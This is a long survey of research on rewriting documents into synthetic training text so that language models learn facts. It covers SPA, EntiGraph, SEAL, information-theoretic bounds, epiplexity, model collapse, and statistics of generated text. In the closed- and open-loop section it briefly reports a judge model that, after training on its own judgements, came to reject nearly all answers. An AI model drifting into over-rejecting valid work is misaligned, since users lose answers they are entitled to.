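| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% |

The MultiHop-RAG scores are for Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama 3 8B, SPA led by somewhat more, scoring 88.36% against 84.44% for Active Reading. EntiGraph's QuALITY score comes from the original experiment, which used GPT-4 Turbo, while the other methods in that column used the much cheaper gpt-oss-120b.

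SEAL was ahead when there was little text, but SPA and Active Reading had overtaken it by about 27 texts per passage, and it ended up nearly 13 points behind plain rephrasing. Many of SEAL's texts were nearly identical. This repetition can be measured by compressing the texts like a computer file, since repetitive text shrinks more. Texts from five passages shrank by a factor of about 19 for SEAL, 9 for questions and answers, 5 for rephrasing, and 4 for both Active Reading and SPA.

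This loss of diversity comes from how SEAL assigns rewards. It tests each text separately, so a text earns no extra reward for differing from the others. Each round trains the generator to write more like the highest-scoring texts, and it settles on one successful style. That works well if the model will train on only five texts per passage. With 3,200, nearly all of the extra text is repetition, so training on it is almost the same as training on copies.

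But more diverse text doesn't always teach more. Question-and-answer text was more repetitive than paraphrases by this measure and still taught more. Active Reading was slightly more diverse than SPA but scored more than five points lower on QuALITY. To find out why, *SPA* trained a separate model on the output of each strategy for five of the articles. Many of the strategies that Active Reading's generator had invented hardly helped, and some left the model worse than before.

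SPA's one-point lead over Active Reading on SQuAD is not strong evidence that its seven prompts are the right ones. At 22 million tokens, single prompts gave between 78.95% (key concepts) and 85.52% (implications). All seven together gave 87.68%, but using only the implications and question-and-answer prompts gave 88.19%. That pair, the best on SQuAD, did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY. Removing prompts one at a time moved the SQuAD score up and down by two or three points with no clear pattern, so SPA's lead may well be chance.

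### Why rephrasing works on one test and not another

On SQuAD, rephrasing came within five points of the best method, but in the EntiGraph experiment it fell far behind. The 120 million generated tokens are about 4,000 times as long as the original SQuAD passages, which implies roughly 150 tokens per passage, compared with 5,000 for a QuALITY article in the EntiGraph experiment. A 150-token passage contains only a few facts, all close to the name of the thing they describe, so connecting distant parts of the text adds little.

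The questions also differ. Every SQuAD answer is a phrase from the passage, and a good paraphrase usually contains that phrase or something close to it. A QuALITY question may ask what the author thinks about something, and the answer may depend on several parts of the article.

The amount of text also differed, with rephrasing generating 4,000 synthetic tokens per source token on SQuAD but only about 29 on QuALITY when Yang and colleagues stopped. *SPA* left rephrasing out of its QuALITY comparison because it had already lost to EntiGraph there, so rephrasing's score at 455 million tokens is unknown. The SQuAD scores are also close together near the top. Even with the passage in the prompt, the model answered only 91.38% of the questions correctly, so a much better method than rephrasing might score only slightly higher.

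The experiment by Lin and colleagues helps separate these explanations. Their 3.5 billion words of paraphrase covered about 6,000 Wikipedia articles, or over half a million words per article, which is similar to the amount of text per passage on SQuAD. Their questions also asked for single facts. Yet paraphrases reached only 25.74%, so neither a shortage of text nor questions that combine several facts can be the whole reason rephrasing fails. The length of the documents and the number of facts probably matter a good deal. The comparison is only rough, though, because the questions were also chosen to be obscure and the model was different. A developer with a few one-page notices can probably rely on paraphrases, but for a 200-page pump manual it would be safer to add text that connects its parts.

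### Questions and answers compared with articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, studied the format of training text in about 4,000 experiments with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. They first finetuned the larger version on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. Even after 40 passes through the articles, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

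To find the cause, they built sets of 20, 200 or 4,000 facts about real and invented people, animals and companies. They presented the same facts as questions and answers, longer conversations, Wikipedia-style articles, or steps in a piece of reasoning, with about the same amount of text per fact in each format. The tests included direct questions, articles with gaps to fill, and problems where the fact was useful but not asked for.

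Models usually did best when the test resembled the training text. Question-and-answer training was an exception because it beat article training even on filling gaps in articles, while article training had no such advantage on questions. This advantage fits the results on invented biographies and capitals, where a model needed practice in producing a fact straight after its subject or after a request. A question-and-answer pair provides both kinds of practice, while an article may state dozens of facts after naming its subject once. Zhao and colleagues consider the advantage hard to explain fully.

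On problems that required reasoning, however, models trained on questions and answers did comparatively badly. Models trained on worked reasoning did best, but still not well. Numbers were also harder to learn than facts about categories or feelings. The finetuned models nearly always gave a number of roughly the right size, but it was often wrong, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Such errors would matter for a shut-off temperature, since 93 °C is as plausible as 83 °C but could wreck the bearing. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion. These were all fairly small finetuning runs, and Zhao and colleagues expect continued pretraining on large amounts of text to behave differently.

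Abonizio and colleagues compared formats on a collection small enough to resemble a company's private files. They made up to 40 variations of each of 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, and used them to train Llama 2, whose own training data ended in 2022. Accuracy on 468 questions kept rising as they added variations. Four prompts together (the three rephrasing styles plus questions and answers) worked better than a single paraphrasing prompt, which Abonizio and colleagues take as evidence for using several prompts. But without the question-and-answer prompt, the three styles did about as well as the single one. The question-and-answer prompt alone also beat the three styles together, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the questions.

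Some of that advantage may come from similarity between the training and test questions. GPT-4o wrote the test questions and, in some conditions, the training questions too, though none were identical. Removing the question-and-answer prompt hurt results more when GPT-4o generated the training text than when Llama 2 did, which fits this explanation. The same problem could affect any experiment that trains on generated questions and tests on similar ones.

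### Auxiliary views with the amount of text held equal

Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing whether models could complete sentences, as well as answer multiple-choice questions. Their auxiliary views were textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions and answers in the style of an online forum. When they resumed the pretraining of the seven-billion-parameter model, its multiple-choice accuracy was as follows:

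| Text about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, nine paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Auxiliary views clearly helped even at this large batch size, where paraphrases did not. Explanations unsurprisingly helped with inference. The gain on factual questions is more interesting, because each question tests a single source sentence, which the models with auxiliary views had trained on less often.

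However, the model trained only on auxiliary views did worse on the factual sentence completions, which stay close to the source's wording. It gave the right ending an average log probability of −11.99, compared with −10.00 for the model trained on the originals and −9.56 for the one trained on the mixture. Keeping the original in the training data therefore makes sense when a model must reproduce a part number or a legal clause exactly.

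In the main experiments, the benefit of auxiliary views grew with model size, from a small gain at one billion parameters to a larger one at seven billion and the largest at 32 billion. Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, although the two largest models had originally trained at higher rates, and they think this choice may have understated the trend. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also improved multiple-choice accuracy in five models from other series, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 on inference.

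Related OpenAI models wrote both the auxiliary views and the tests, so the views might have helped by containing the test answers. Lee and colleagues searched the texts for the exact words of each answer. For factual items, 70% of the answers appeared in the originals and 60% in at least one of 49 paraphrases, but only 33% in the auxiliary views. For inference items, the originals and the auxiliary views each contained 51%. So the views did not help by repeating the answers more often. However, the search could not detect views that stated the same inference as a test item in different words. A trial with blog posts and other explanations written by people gave similar results, but it covered only two documents.

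The form of the auxiliary view hardly mattered. Models trained on just one form, whether textbooks, forum answers or blog posts, scored within about one point of each other on both kinds of question. Lee and colleagues also tried adding background material, either works the document cites or textbook chapters on its prerequisites. This helped when added to the paraphrases, but when it replaced some of them, factual recall suffered and inference stayed about the same. Background is worth adding if there is compute to spare, but text about the document itself should take priority.

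### Does a stronger generator write better training text?

Lee and colleagues used eleven generator set-ups to write auxiliary views and trained the same model on each one's output. The model's best accuracy on factual questions ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. Neither the generator's size nor its knowledge of the subject predicted the result. The best score came from gpt-oss-20B, which had the least knowledge of the subject. Generators that wrote more text tended to produce better training text (a correlation of 0.68), perhaps because the model trained on fewer repetitions.

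The generator's strength might not matter, because the generator is given the document and only needs to present it in another form. Other experiments partly support this. Abonizio and colleagues found that Llama 2 learned as well from Llama 2's paraphrases as from GPT-4o's. Lin and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from its own text than from a 70-billion-parameter model's text (66.25% against 62.26%). The larger model also learned more from its own text than from the smaller one's. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from text close to its existing knowledge and understanding. In the SEAL experiments, GPT-4.1's text was better than the untrained small model's for single passages but slightly worse for 200 passages.

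In *SPA*, however, accuracy on QuALITY depended on which model generated the text. With 27 million tokens of questions and answers, accuracy was 52.99% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and 47.47% when gpt-oss-120b did. With SPA's seven prompts, it was 55.49% with GPT-4o's text and 52.26% with gpt-oss-120b's. Lee and colleagues' results may differ because most of their questions concern a single sentence, which even a weak generator can restate, whereas a generator has to understand what a whole story is about to write useful questions about it. Lee and colleagues also caution that a weak generator may not understand sources in highly specialised fields well enough to explain them.

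## Can a rewritten text teach anything that its source does not contain?

A generator that rewrites a document can draw only on the document and on what it learned in training. The data processing inequality is a theorem that says processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. Yet models trained on EntiGraph or Active Reading texts learned far more than models trained on the originals, so either the extra knowledge came from the generator or this kind of information is the wrong measure of what a model can learn from a text.

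### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a mechanic knows only that the Tarn 40 shuts itself off at a whole number of degrees from 75 to 90, with all 16 values equally likely. Finding the right one takes four yes-or-no questions, so the mechanic is missing four bits of information. The manual supplies all four. A smudged copy in which the number could be either 83 or 88 supplies only three. Photocopying the smudged page cannot recover the missing bit, no matter how many copies are made.

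Let X stand for the facts, D for the source document, G for the generator's own knowledge and S for the synthetic text. Then

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; G | D)

The left side is the mutual information between the facts and the synthetic text. The first term on the right is the information the document contains about the facts, and the second is the additional information about them from the generator's knowledge.

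Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive a bound of this form for models trained with some outside signal. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what D, G and S together reveal about X:

I(X; D, G) + I(X; S | D, G) = I(X; S) + I(X; D, G | S)

The second term on the left is zero, because the generator writes S from D and G alone. The last term cannot be negative. So I(X; S) is at most I(X; D, G), which splits into the two terms of the bound. Picking words at random makes the texts more varied but adds no information about the facts, because the random choices are unrelated to them.

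When a generator that has never come across the pump paraphrases its manual, the second term is zero, and the paraphrase can supply at most four bits about the temperature. If the generator's training data included mechanics' forums, it might add that the sensor reads high in summer. A model trained on that text learns from the manual and also from the generator, which is known as distillation. The generator might also add something false, such as a restart temperature of 60 °C. The text then contains more claims but no more information about the pump. It may even be less informative, because a reader who cannot tell the invented claims from the real ones has less reason to trust any of them.

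Distillation could account for some of the gains from synthetic text. In Yang and colleagues' work on EntiGraph, however, the small model answered more questions about the articles correctly than GPT-4 did without seeing the articles. Distillation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Yang and colleagues also read a few of the books and checked some of the generated texts against them. They found no factual errors, but they expect more fabrication with harder material such as research papers.

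### Synthetic samples in statistics

A similar result holds for Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity, such as an average, from a sample. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) considers an analyst who builds a generator from a real sample alone and adds the generated data to that sample. It proves that the combined data have exactly as much Fisher information as the real sample. The probability of the combined data is the probability of the real sample times the probability of the generated data given that sample. Only the first factor depends on the unknown quantity, so the second disappears when one takes the logarithm and differentiates with respect to that quantity.

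Suppose an engineer measures the shut-off temperature of 20 pumps and finds a standard deviation of 2 °C. The standard error of the average is 2/√20, or about 0.45 °C. If the engineer generates 980 more measurements from a curve fitted to the first 20 and treats all 1,000 as real, the same formula gives about 0.06 °C. The average looks seven times as precise, although the engineer has still measured only 20 pumps. Similarly, fifty rewrites of a medical case report are still evidence from one patient.

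Dale and colleagues do not conclude that generated data are useless. Someone training an image classifier can rotate the photographs so that the classifier does not associate "sky" with the top of the picture. The rotated copies contain no new scenes, but they convey something the developer knows about scenes in general. Shuffling the sentences of a biography seems to work similarly. It conveys that a person's employer does not depend on where the text mentions it, which is knowledge about biographies rather than about the person.

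### Connecting what a document leaves apart

Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph creates no knowledge and only rearranges what the documents contain into a form that is easier to learn. They support this with a mathematical model in which a document is a set of stated relations between entities. Relations have a direction, so A–B and B–A are different pairs. A learner that trains on the document knows the stated relations and infers nothing from them. The generator then repeats three steps:

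1. It picks an ordered pair of entities, x and y, at random.
2. It searches the document's relations for a path that leads from x to y.
3. If it finds one, it writes a text that relates x to every entity on the path, including y. Otherwise it writes nothing.

After training on the new text, the learner knows those relations too.

Suppose the pump manual contains three relations on pages far apart. A dry bearing (A) leads to overheating (B), overheating leads to an automatic shut-off (C), and a shut-off leads to a restart by hand (D). Four entities form 12 ordered pairs, and the learner starts with three of them, or 25%. It can reach three more, A–C, B–D and A–D, by following the chain. It can't reach the other six because they run backwards.

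The generator relates A to C if it draws either A–C or A–D, because the path from A to D passes through C. The chance of this on any one draw is 2/12, so the chance that A–C is still missing after t draws is (10/12)^t. Only one draw produces B–D and only one produces A–D, so for each of these the chance is (11/12)^t. The expected share of pairs that the learner knows after t draws is therefore

(3 + [1 − (10/12)^t] + 2[1 − (11/12)^t]) / 12

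| Draws | Expected share of pairs known |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 12 | 43% |
| 24 | 48% |
| 48 | just under 50% |

The first 12 draws add 18 percentage points and the next 12 add fewer than 5, because more and more draws land on pairs the learner has already learned. The share never passes 50%, since only 6 of the 12 pairs are reachable.

Larger graphs behave the same way. Each missing pair has its own rate, which is high if many paths run through it and low if it lies at the end of a long chain, so the total is a mixture of exponential curves. It rises in a roughly straight line at first, then more like a logarithm, and finally levels off. Yang and colleagues found that such a curve closely fits their measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. This is only weak evidence for the mechanism, because a formula with several adjustable rates can fit many curves that flatten out, and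 the measured one has not yet reached its ceiling.

The ceiling depends on how well connected the source is. For a large random graph in which each entity has λ stated relations on average, the ceiling is about (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). This is about 88% of all pairs with three relations per entity, but only about 34% with one and a half. A manual whose parts have little to do with one another therefore leaves the generator far fewer pairs to connect. Generating more text cannot raise the ceiling unless the generator adds relations from its own knowledge or makes them up.

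This is consistent with the data processing inequality because all six reachable pairs follow from the three stated ones. A reader who can follow the chain could derive them all from the source. The rewritten text helps the model's learner only because that learner cannot follow the chain.

The same assumption makes ordinary paraphrases useless in the graph model. Restating A–B changes nothing, because the learner acquired that fact when it first trained on the document. But in the biography experiments, new wording and a new sentence order made a very large difference, even though the facts were already in the text. Explaining this result requires a learner that can fail to acquire even facts that the text states outright.

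### Readers with limited abilities

Mutual information measures what a reader could learn if they could carry out any calculation, however long. An encrypted message is therefore as informative as its decrypted version, since such a reader could always break the code. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead define information relative to a reader limited to a set V of prediction methods.

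To see how this works, let T be a text and Y the answer to a question. Each method in V assigns a probability to the right answer, which gives it a loss just as in language model training. H(Y | T) is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve with the text, and H(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

I(T → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the text can increase usable information. Suppose an edition of the pump manual gives the temperature only in binary, as 1010011. Its mutual information with the temperature is still four bits, but a reader who cannot convert binary gets no usable information from it. A rewrite that gives "83 °C" supplies all four bits to that reader.

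Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, and they describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. The inequality applies to mutual information, which is a different quantity, so it can still hold when computation creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the relationship more carefully, saying that a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

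Usable information explains why a clearer text helps a reader who has the text at hand, but less about training. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that the concept restricts the methods a reader may use but does not count the work of finding a good one. This omission matters in the biography experiments, where the small network was always capable of linking names to employers, but training on a single biography per person did not lead it to do so.

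### Measuring what a learner can absorb

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is meant to capture how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It starts from all the programs that can predict the data within a set amount of computing time. Each program P has a cost in bits, made up of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions:

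|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(data)]

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data. The rest of that description is the time-bounded entropy, the portion of the data that still looks random. The same word repeated a million times has low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it. Random characters also have low epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a simple guess. Data have high epiplexity when predicting them well takes a long and detailed program.

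Finzi and colleagues use cellular automata to show that computation can create such structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The models soon predicted perfectly for one rule and made no progress for another. For a third, the loss kept falling slowly during training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so the difference comes from the kind of processing.

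Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, had already created learnable structure in a similar way, by passing random characters through randomly initialised neural networks. Models trained on the output predicted several kinds of simple data better than chance without having trained on them, and they learned faster when finetuned on real text. Bloem describes this as trading computation for data. The random networks contain no information about the world, so the models must have learned general patterns of prediction, such as predicting that a character that has been frequent so far will remain frequent.

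The order in which a text presents its material also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to work out which moves could have led to the position, and it had higher epiplexity. After finetuning, models trained on the second order were as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the first, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So a rewrite that makes a text harder to predict can sometimes teach more.

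### How to estimate epiplexity, and what it leaves out

Searching through all possible programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and look at its loss curve. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between the curve and the final loss:

Σ (loss on text i when the network first meets it − loss of the finished network on text i)

Suppose the average loss on six equal blocks of text is 4.0, 3.4, 2.9, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0, and the finished network has a loss of 2.0 on all of them. The differences add up to 5.0, and multiplying that by the number of tokens in a block gives the estimate. The estimate is zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and it stays small for very repetitive text however long training continues, because the loss falls almost at once.

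This estimate is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound, and the implied program is not guaranteed to run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also have a stricter method, in which one network learns from text generated by another, but it takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

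The simple method also assumes that each text is an independent sample. Fifty paraphrases of one manual are not independent, so part of the fall in loss would come from memorising the manual's phrases, and this would inflate the estimate of structure.

There is still little evidence that epiplexity predicts anything useful. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average scores on seven tests (r = 0.88), but the correlation rests on only five points. They also built a method that selects training text by its expected epiplexity. With this method, a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% with an existing selection method and 42.2% without selection.

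*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searched for computer programs whose output makes good pretraining data. Models trained on output with higher epiplexity tended to be better at predicting Wikipedia text later, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But epiplexity ranked similar programs poorly. In two of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions. If the same holds for rewrites, epiplexity might distinguish textbook chapters from random noise but not one paraphrasing prompt from another.

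Epiplexity also does not depend on what the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee good results on any particular task. A large collection of chess games probably has far more learnable structure than the Tarn 40 manual, but no model will learn the shut-off temperature from it. A set of paraphrases that consistently gives 38 °C has about as much structure as one that gives 83 °C. So a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document still has to test the model on such questions.

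### Closed and open loops

The theories so far cover a single round of rewriting. A model could also train on its own text, write more text, train on that and so on. Li and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to each round. If Zₜ is the model after t rounds and nothing enters the process from outside, then

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

They call such a loop closed. It can preserve the model's information about the world at best, and in practice some gets lost, because each round trains on a limited sample of text. An open loop receives some outside signal E, which raises the limit:

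I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; E | Zₜ)

The signal could be new human text, a program that checks proofs, or a fixed set of grading rules. It has to give the model new information and must not drift as the model changes.

Li and colleagues saw such drift in a model they trained to judge other models' answers. The model had to infer what each user wanted, and each new version trained on the previous version's judgements. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, even though its criticisms looked reasonable at each step. Li and colleagues mention this as a case from ongoing work and give no figures, so it is an example of the argument but not a test of it.

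By this standard, rewriting a document is an open loop even when the same model is both generator and learner, as in SEAL. The document supplies facts that the model did not have, and the test questions SEAL uses to reward its generator are a second outside signal. The loop would close if the developer discarded the document after the first round and had the model paraphrase its own paraphrases. If "83" became "about 80" in one round, nothing in later rounds could restore the original number.

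### Model collapse

Experiments have found the gradual decline that the closed-loop argument predicts, which researchers now call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which reported that indiscriminate training on generated text causes "irreversible defects". *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

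*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) notes in a survey of the research that rare content is especially easy to lose. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions that the pump's sensor reads high in summer, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. There is still a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance that none of 1,000 generated texts will mention it. A new model trained only on a sample without it cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

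Whether training on model-generated text makes successive models worse depends largely on whether the developer keeps the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original collection contained, and the next model was trained from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories. When the new stories were added to all the earlier data, the models stayed as good or improved slightly.

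Adding stories also makes the training set larger, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried training sets that grew at the same rate but contained only newly generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data evidently do more than make the training set larger.

They explain this with linear regression, a simpler case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data generated by the previous model. The table shows roughly how the error grows in each setting, in multiples of the first model's error. The last column gives upper limits.

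| Models trained in sequence | New data replace old | New data replace old, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

When each model's generated data replace the previous data, every model adds the same amount of new error. If the amount of generated data grows, the i-th model adds only 1/i as much, but the total error still grows without limit. If the developer keeps all the data, the newest data make up 1/i of the total and add only 1/i² as much error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error the first model adds. *Context Collapse* (2026) likewise proves that in linear regression, error grows without limit under replacement and stays bounded when data accumulate.

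These results give only limited support to the claim that keeping real data prevents collapse. The "real" stories in the language experiment were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether the variety of human writing survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, keeping all the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Even a bounded error can be large, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

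Nobody has settled how much real data is enough. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, a 2025 proof shows that keeping any fixed share of real data in each round limits how far the model can drift. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, cites evidence that small fixed shares are not sufficient. These findings may be compatible, because with a very small share the limit could be so high that the model becomes useless long before reaching it.

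These conditions are very different from those of a developer who generates every rewrite directly from the original manual, keeps the manual in the training data and adds replay. Collapse becomes a concern when the developer uses rewrites as the source for further rewrites.

### Can a model gain from its own text?

Li and colleagues' inequality does not fully support their claim that synthetic data improve a model only if the loop is open. The inequality limits how much information a model has about the world. Test scores also depend on how well the model can use that information, which a closed loop could improve.

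An experiment by Su and colleagues partly tests this. They had GPT-2, an early language model, generate text without prompts or documents, then trained a copy of GPT-2 on that text. The copy became worse at predicting natural text, as the closed-loop argument implies. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 24.7 to 26.6 on web text similar to GPT-2's original training data. But after finetuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the copy averaged 76.0, compared with 73.9 for the original. When they also trained the generator to increase the epiplexity of its output, the GLUE average rose to 76.7, while perplexity on web text rose to 27.4.

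The GLUE gain is uncertain. Most of it came from one of the seven tests, on which the original model's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs. Su and colleagues call the result preliminary. They also found that the procedure did not improve models that started from random weights, which suggests that any benefit came from what GPT-2 had already learned.

The gain, if real, does not contradict the inequality, because the copy may have been easier to finetune even with less information about natural text. Similarly, a model that has learned the three relations in the pump manual could write that a dry bearing eventually makes a manual restart necessary, train on that sentence, and then answer a question it used to get wrong. But a model that has never trained on the manual, or on anything else that gives the shut-off temperature, would produce 83 °C only by chance, however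 much it wrote about pumps.

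## How does model-generated text differ from human writing, and what is lost in rewriting?

Language models drop details and make mistakes when they rewrite text, although a rewrite could in theory keep everything in its source. Even their accurate text differs from what people write. Researchers study the style of generated text with statistics such as perplexity and entropy, and its content by comparing rewrites with their sources. Both are necessary because text that reads just like human writing can still get a fact wrong, such as a shut-off temperature.

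### Predictability and variety

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a particular language model to predict. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(total loss / number of tokens)

At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and generated answers to the same questions and writing tasks. The human answers came from Databricks-Dolly-15K, a public collection, and the generated ones came from twelve models of very different sizes. They measured perplexity with two Llama 3.1 models.

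| Measure | Human answers | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter Llama | 7.04 | 1.32 for its own answers, 2.60 for other models' |
| Median perplexity for the 70-billion-parameter Llama | 5.44 | 1.21 for its own answers, 2.11 for other models' |
| Variety of wording (0 to 100) | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Variety of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.9713 | 0.9507 |

Generated text has low perplexity partly because a generator mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other models tend to assign them high probability too. The generated answers were also about three times as long, which probably lowers their perplexity further because a model has more context for the later tokens. Perplexity also doesn't show why a text is surprising, since rare facts and typing errors both raise it.

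The score for wording is based on Self-BLEU, which measures how many of an answer's short word sequences also occur in the other answers. It detects repeated phrases but not ideas repeated in different words. To measure variety of meaning, Schaffelder and Gatt turned sentences into vectors that represent what they mean and averaged the distance between pairs. The gap on this measure was small, perhaps because answers to the same questions have similar content whoever writes them. The measure can also miss differences in exact details, since a sentence with "83 °C" and one with "38 °C" will usually have similar vectors.

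Vocabulary growth is the rate at which new words appear as a collection of text gets longer. It roughly follows Heaps' law:

V(n) = K · n^β

where V(n) is the number of distinct words among the first n, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. With K = 10 and β = 0.6, a collection has about 2,500 distinct words after 10,000 words and 10,000 after 100,000. With β = 0.5, the figures are only 1,000 and about 3,200. Schaffelder and Gatt found that vocabulary grew much faster in the human answers than in those of any generator. The measure has a blind spot too, because a misspelling counts as a new word.

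Part of the difference in variety may come from comparing many human writers with one model at a time. Schaffelder and Gatt also finetuned the two Llama models on answers from Llama alone or on a mixture from four models of similar size. Training on the mixture made both models better at predicting new human answers, while training on Llama's answers alone made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same. Using several generators may therefore bring synthetic text somewhat closer to human text.

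### Predictable text that is hard to compress

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that machine-written text compressed less than human text, even though it was more predictable to GPT-2. They compressed 200 human and machine-written texts with the program gzip and divided each compressed size by the original size. The average ratio was 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. Machine text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2, compared with 40.0 for human text.

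Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings of characters, without using any knowledge of English. A mechanic's log might read "Pump 3 stopped, bearing hot. Pump 4 stopped, bearing hot. Pump 5 stopped, glove in intake." Gzip can shorten the repeated phrases, but a language model would give "glove" a low probability. A generated version might say that the third pump shut down because its bearing overheated and that the fourth switched itself off for the same reason. This version has less repetition for gzip to remove, although each word is easy to predict. Creanga and Dinu offer a similar explanation, that models choose safe continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do.

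That need not conflict with the slower vocabulary growth that Schaffelder and Gatt found. A model may avoid repeating a word within one page but use the same limited set of words on thousands of pages. Compressing one text at a time also cannot detect repetition between texts, the kind of repetition that made SEAL's output less diverse. Creanga and Dinu's result is less secure than the perplexity result because they do not mention matching the texts for length, and gzip compresses short files less well. Most of the machine text in their source dataset also came from Bloomz, an older model.

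Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated the entropy rate of text, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the preceding ones. The estimate was about 0.6 bits per word for essays from 18 models, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for spoken. This agrees with the perplexity results but adds little support, because the estimates extrapolate from contexts of at most six symbols, and Scharringhausen warns that the samples are probably too small for those contexts. Two of the estimates were also negative, which is impossible for an entropy rate.

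### Fewer words, used more evenly

Entropy can also describe how often a text uses each word, regardless of order. There is a whole family of such measures, called Rényi entropies. If pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of word i, the entropy of order α is

H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy of order 0 is the logarithm of the number of distinct words. As the order rises, common words count for more. Order 1, defined as a limit, is Shannon entropy. Order 2, called collision entropy, depends on the chance that two randomly chosen words from the text are the same. At infinite order, only the frequency of the most common word matters.

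Suppose one 100-word text uses "the" 50 times and 50 other words once each, while another uses 20 words five times each.

| Measure | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 51 | 20 |
| Order 0 | 5.67 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Order 1 (Shannon) | 3.82 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Order 2 (collision) | 1.97 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Infinite order | 1.00 bit | 4.32 bits |

The second text has lost more than half of the vocabulary, but its entropy is higher at every order shown above 0 because no single word dominates.

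Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly finetuned GPT-2 on its own output, the kind of loop that can lead to model collapse. After nine rounds, a sample of 13,000 words had 24% fewer distinct words than before, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, mainly because function words had become less common. In longer samples, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. In samples of up to 1,000 words, however, the later model used more distinct words than the original.

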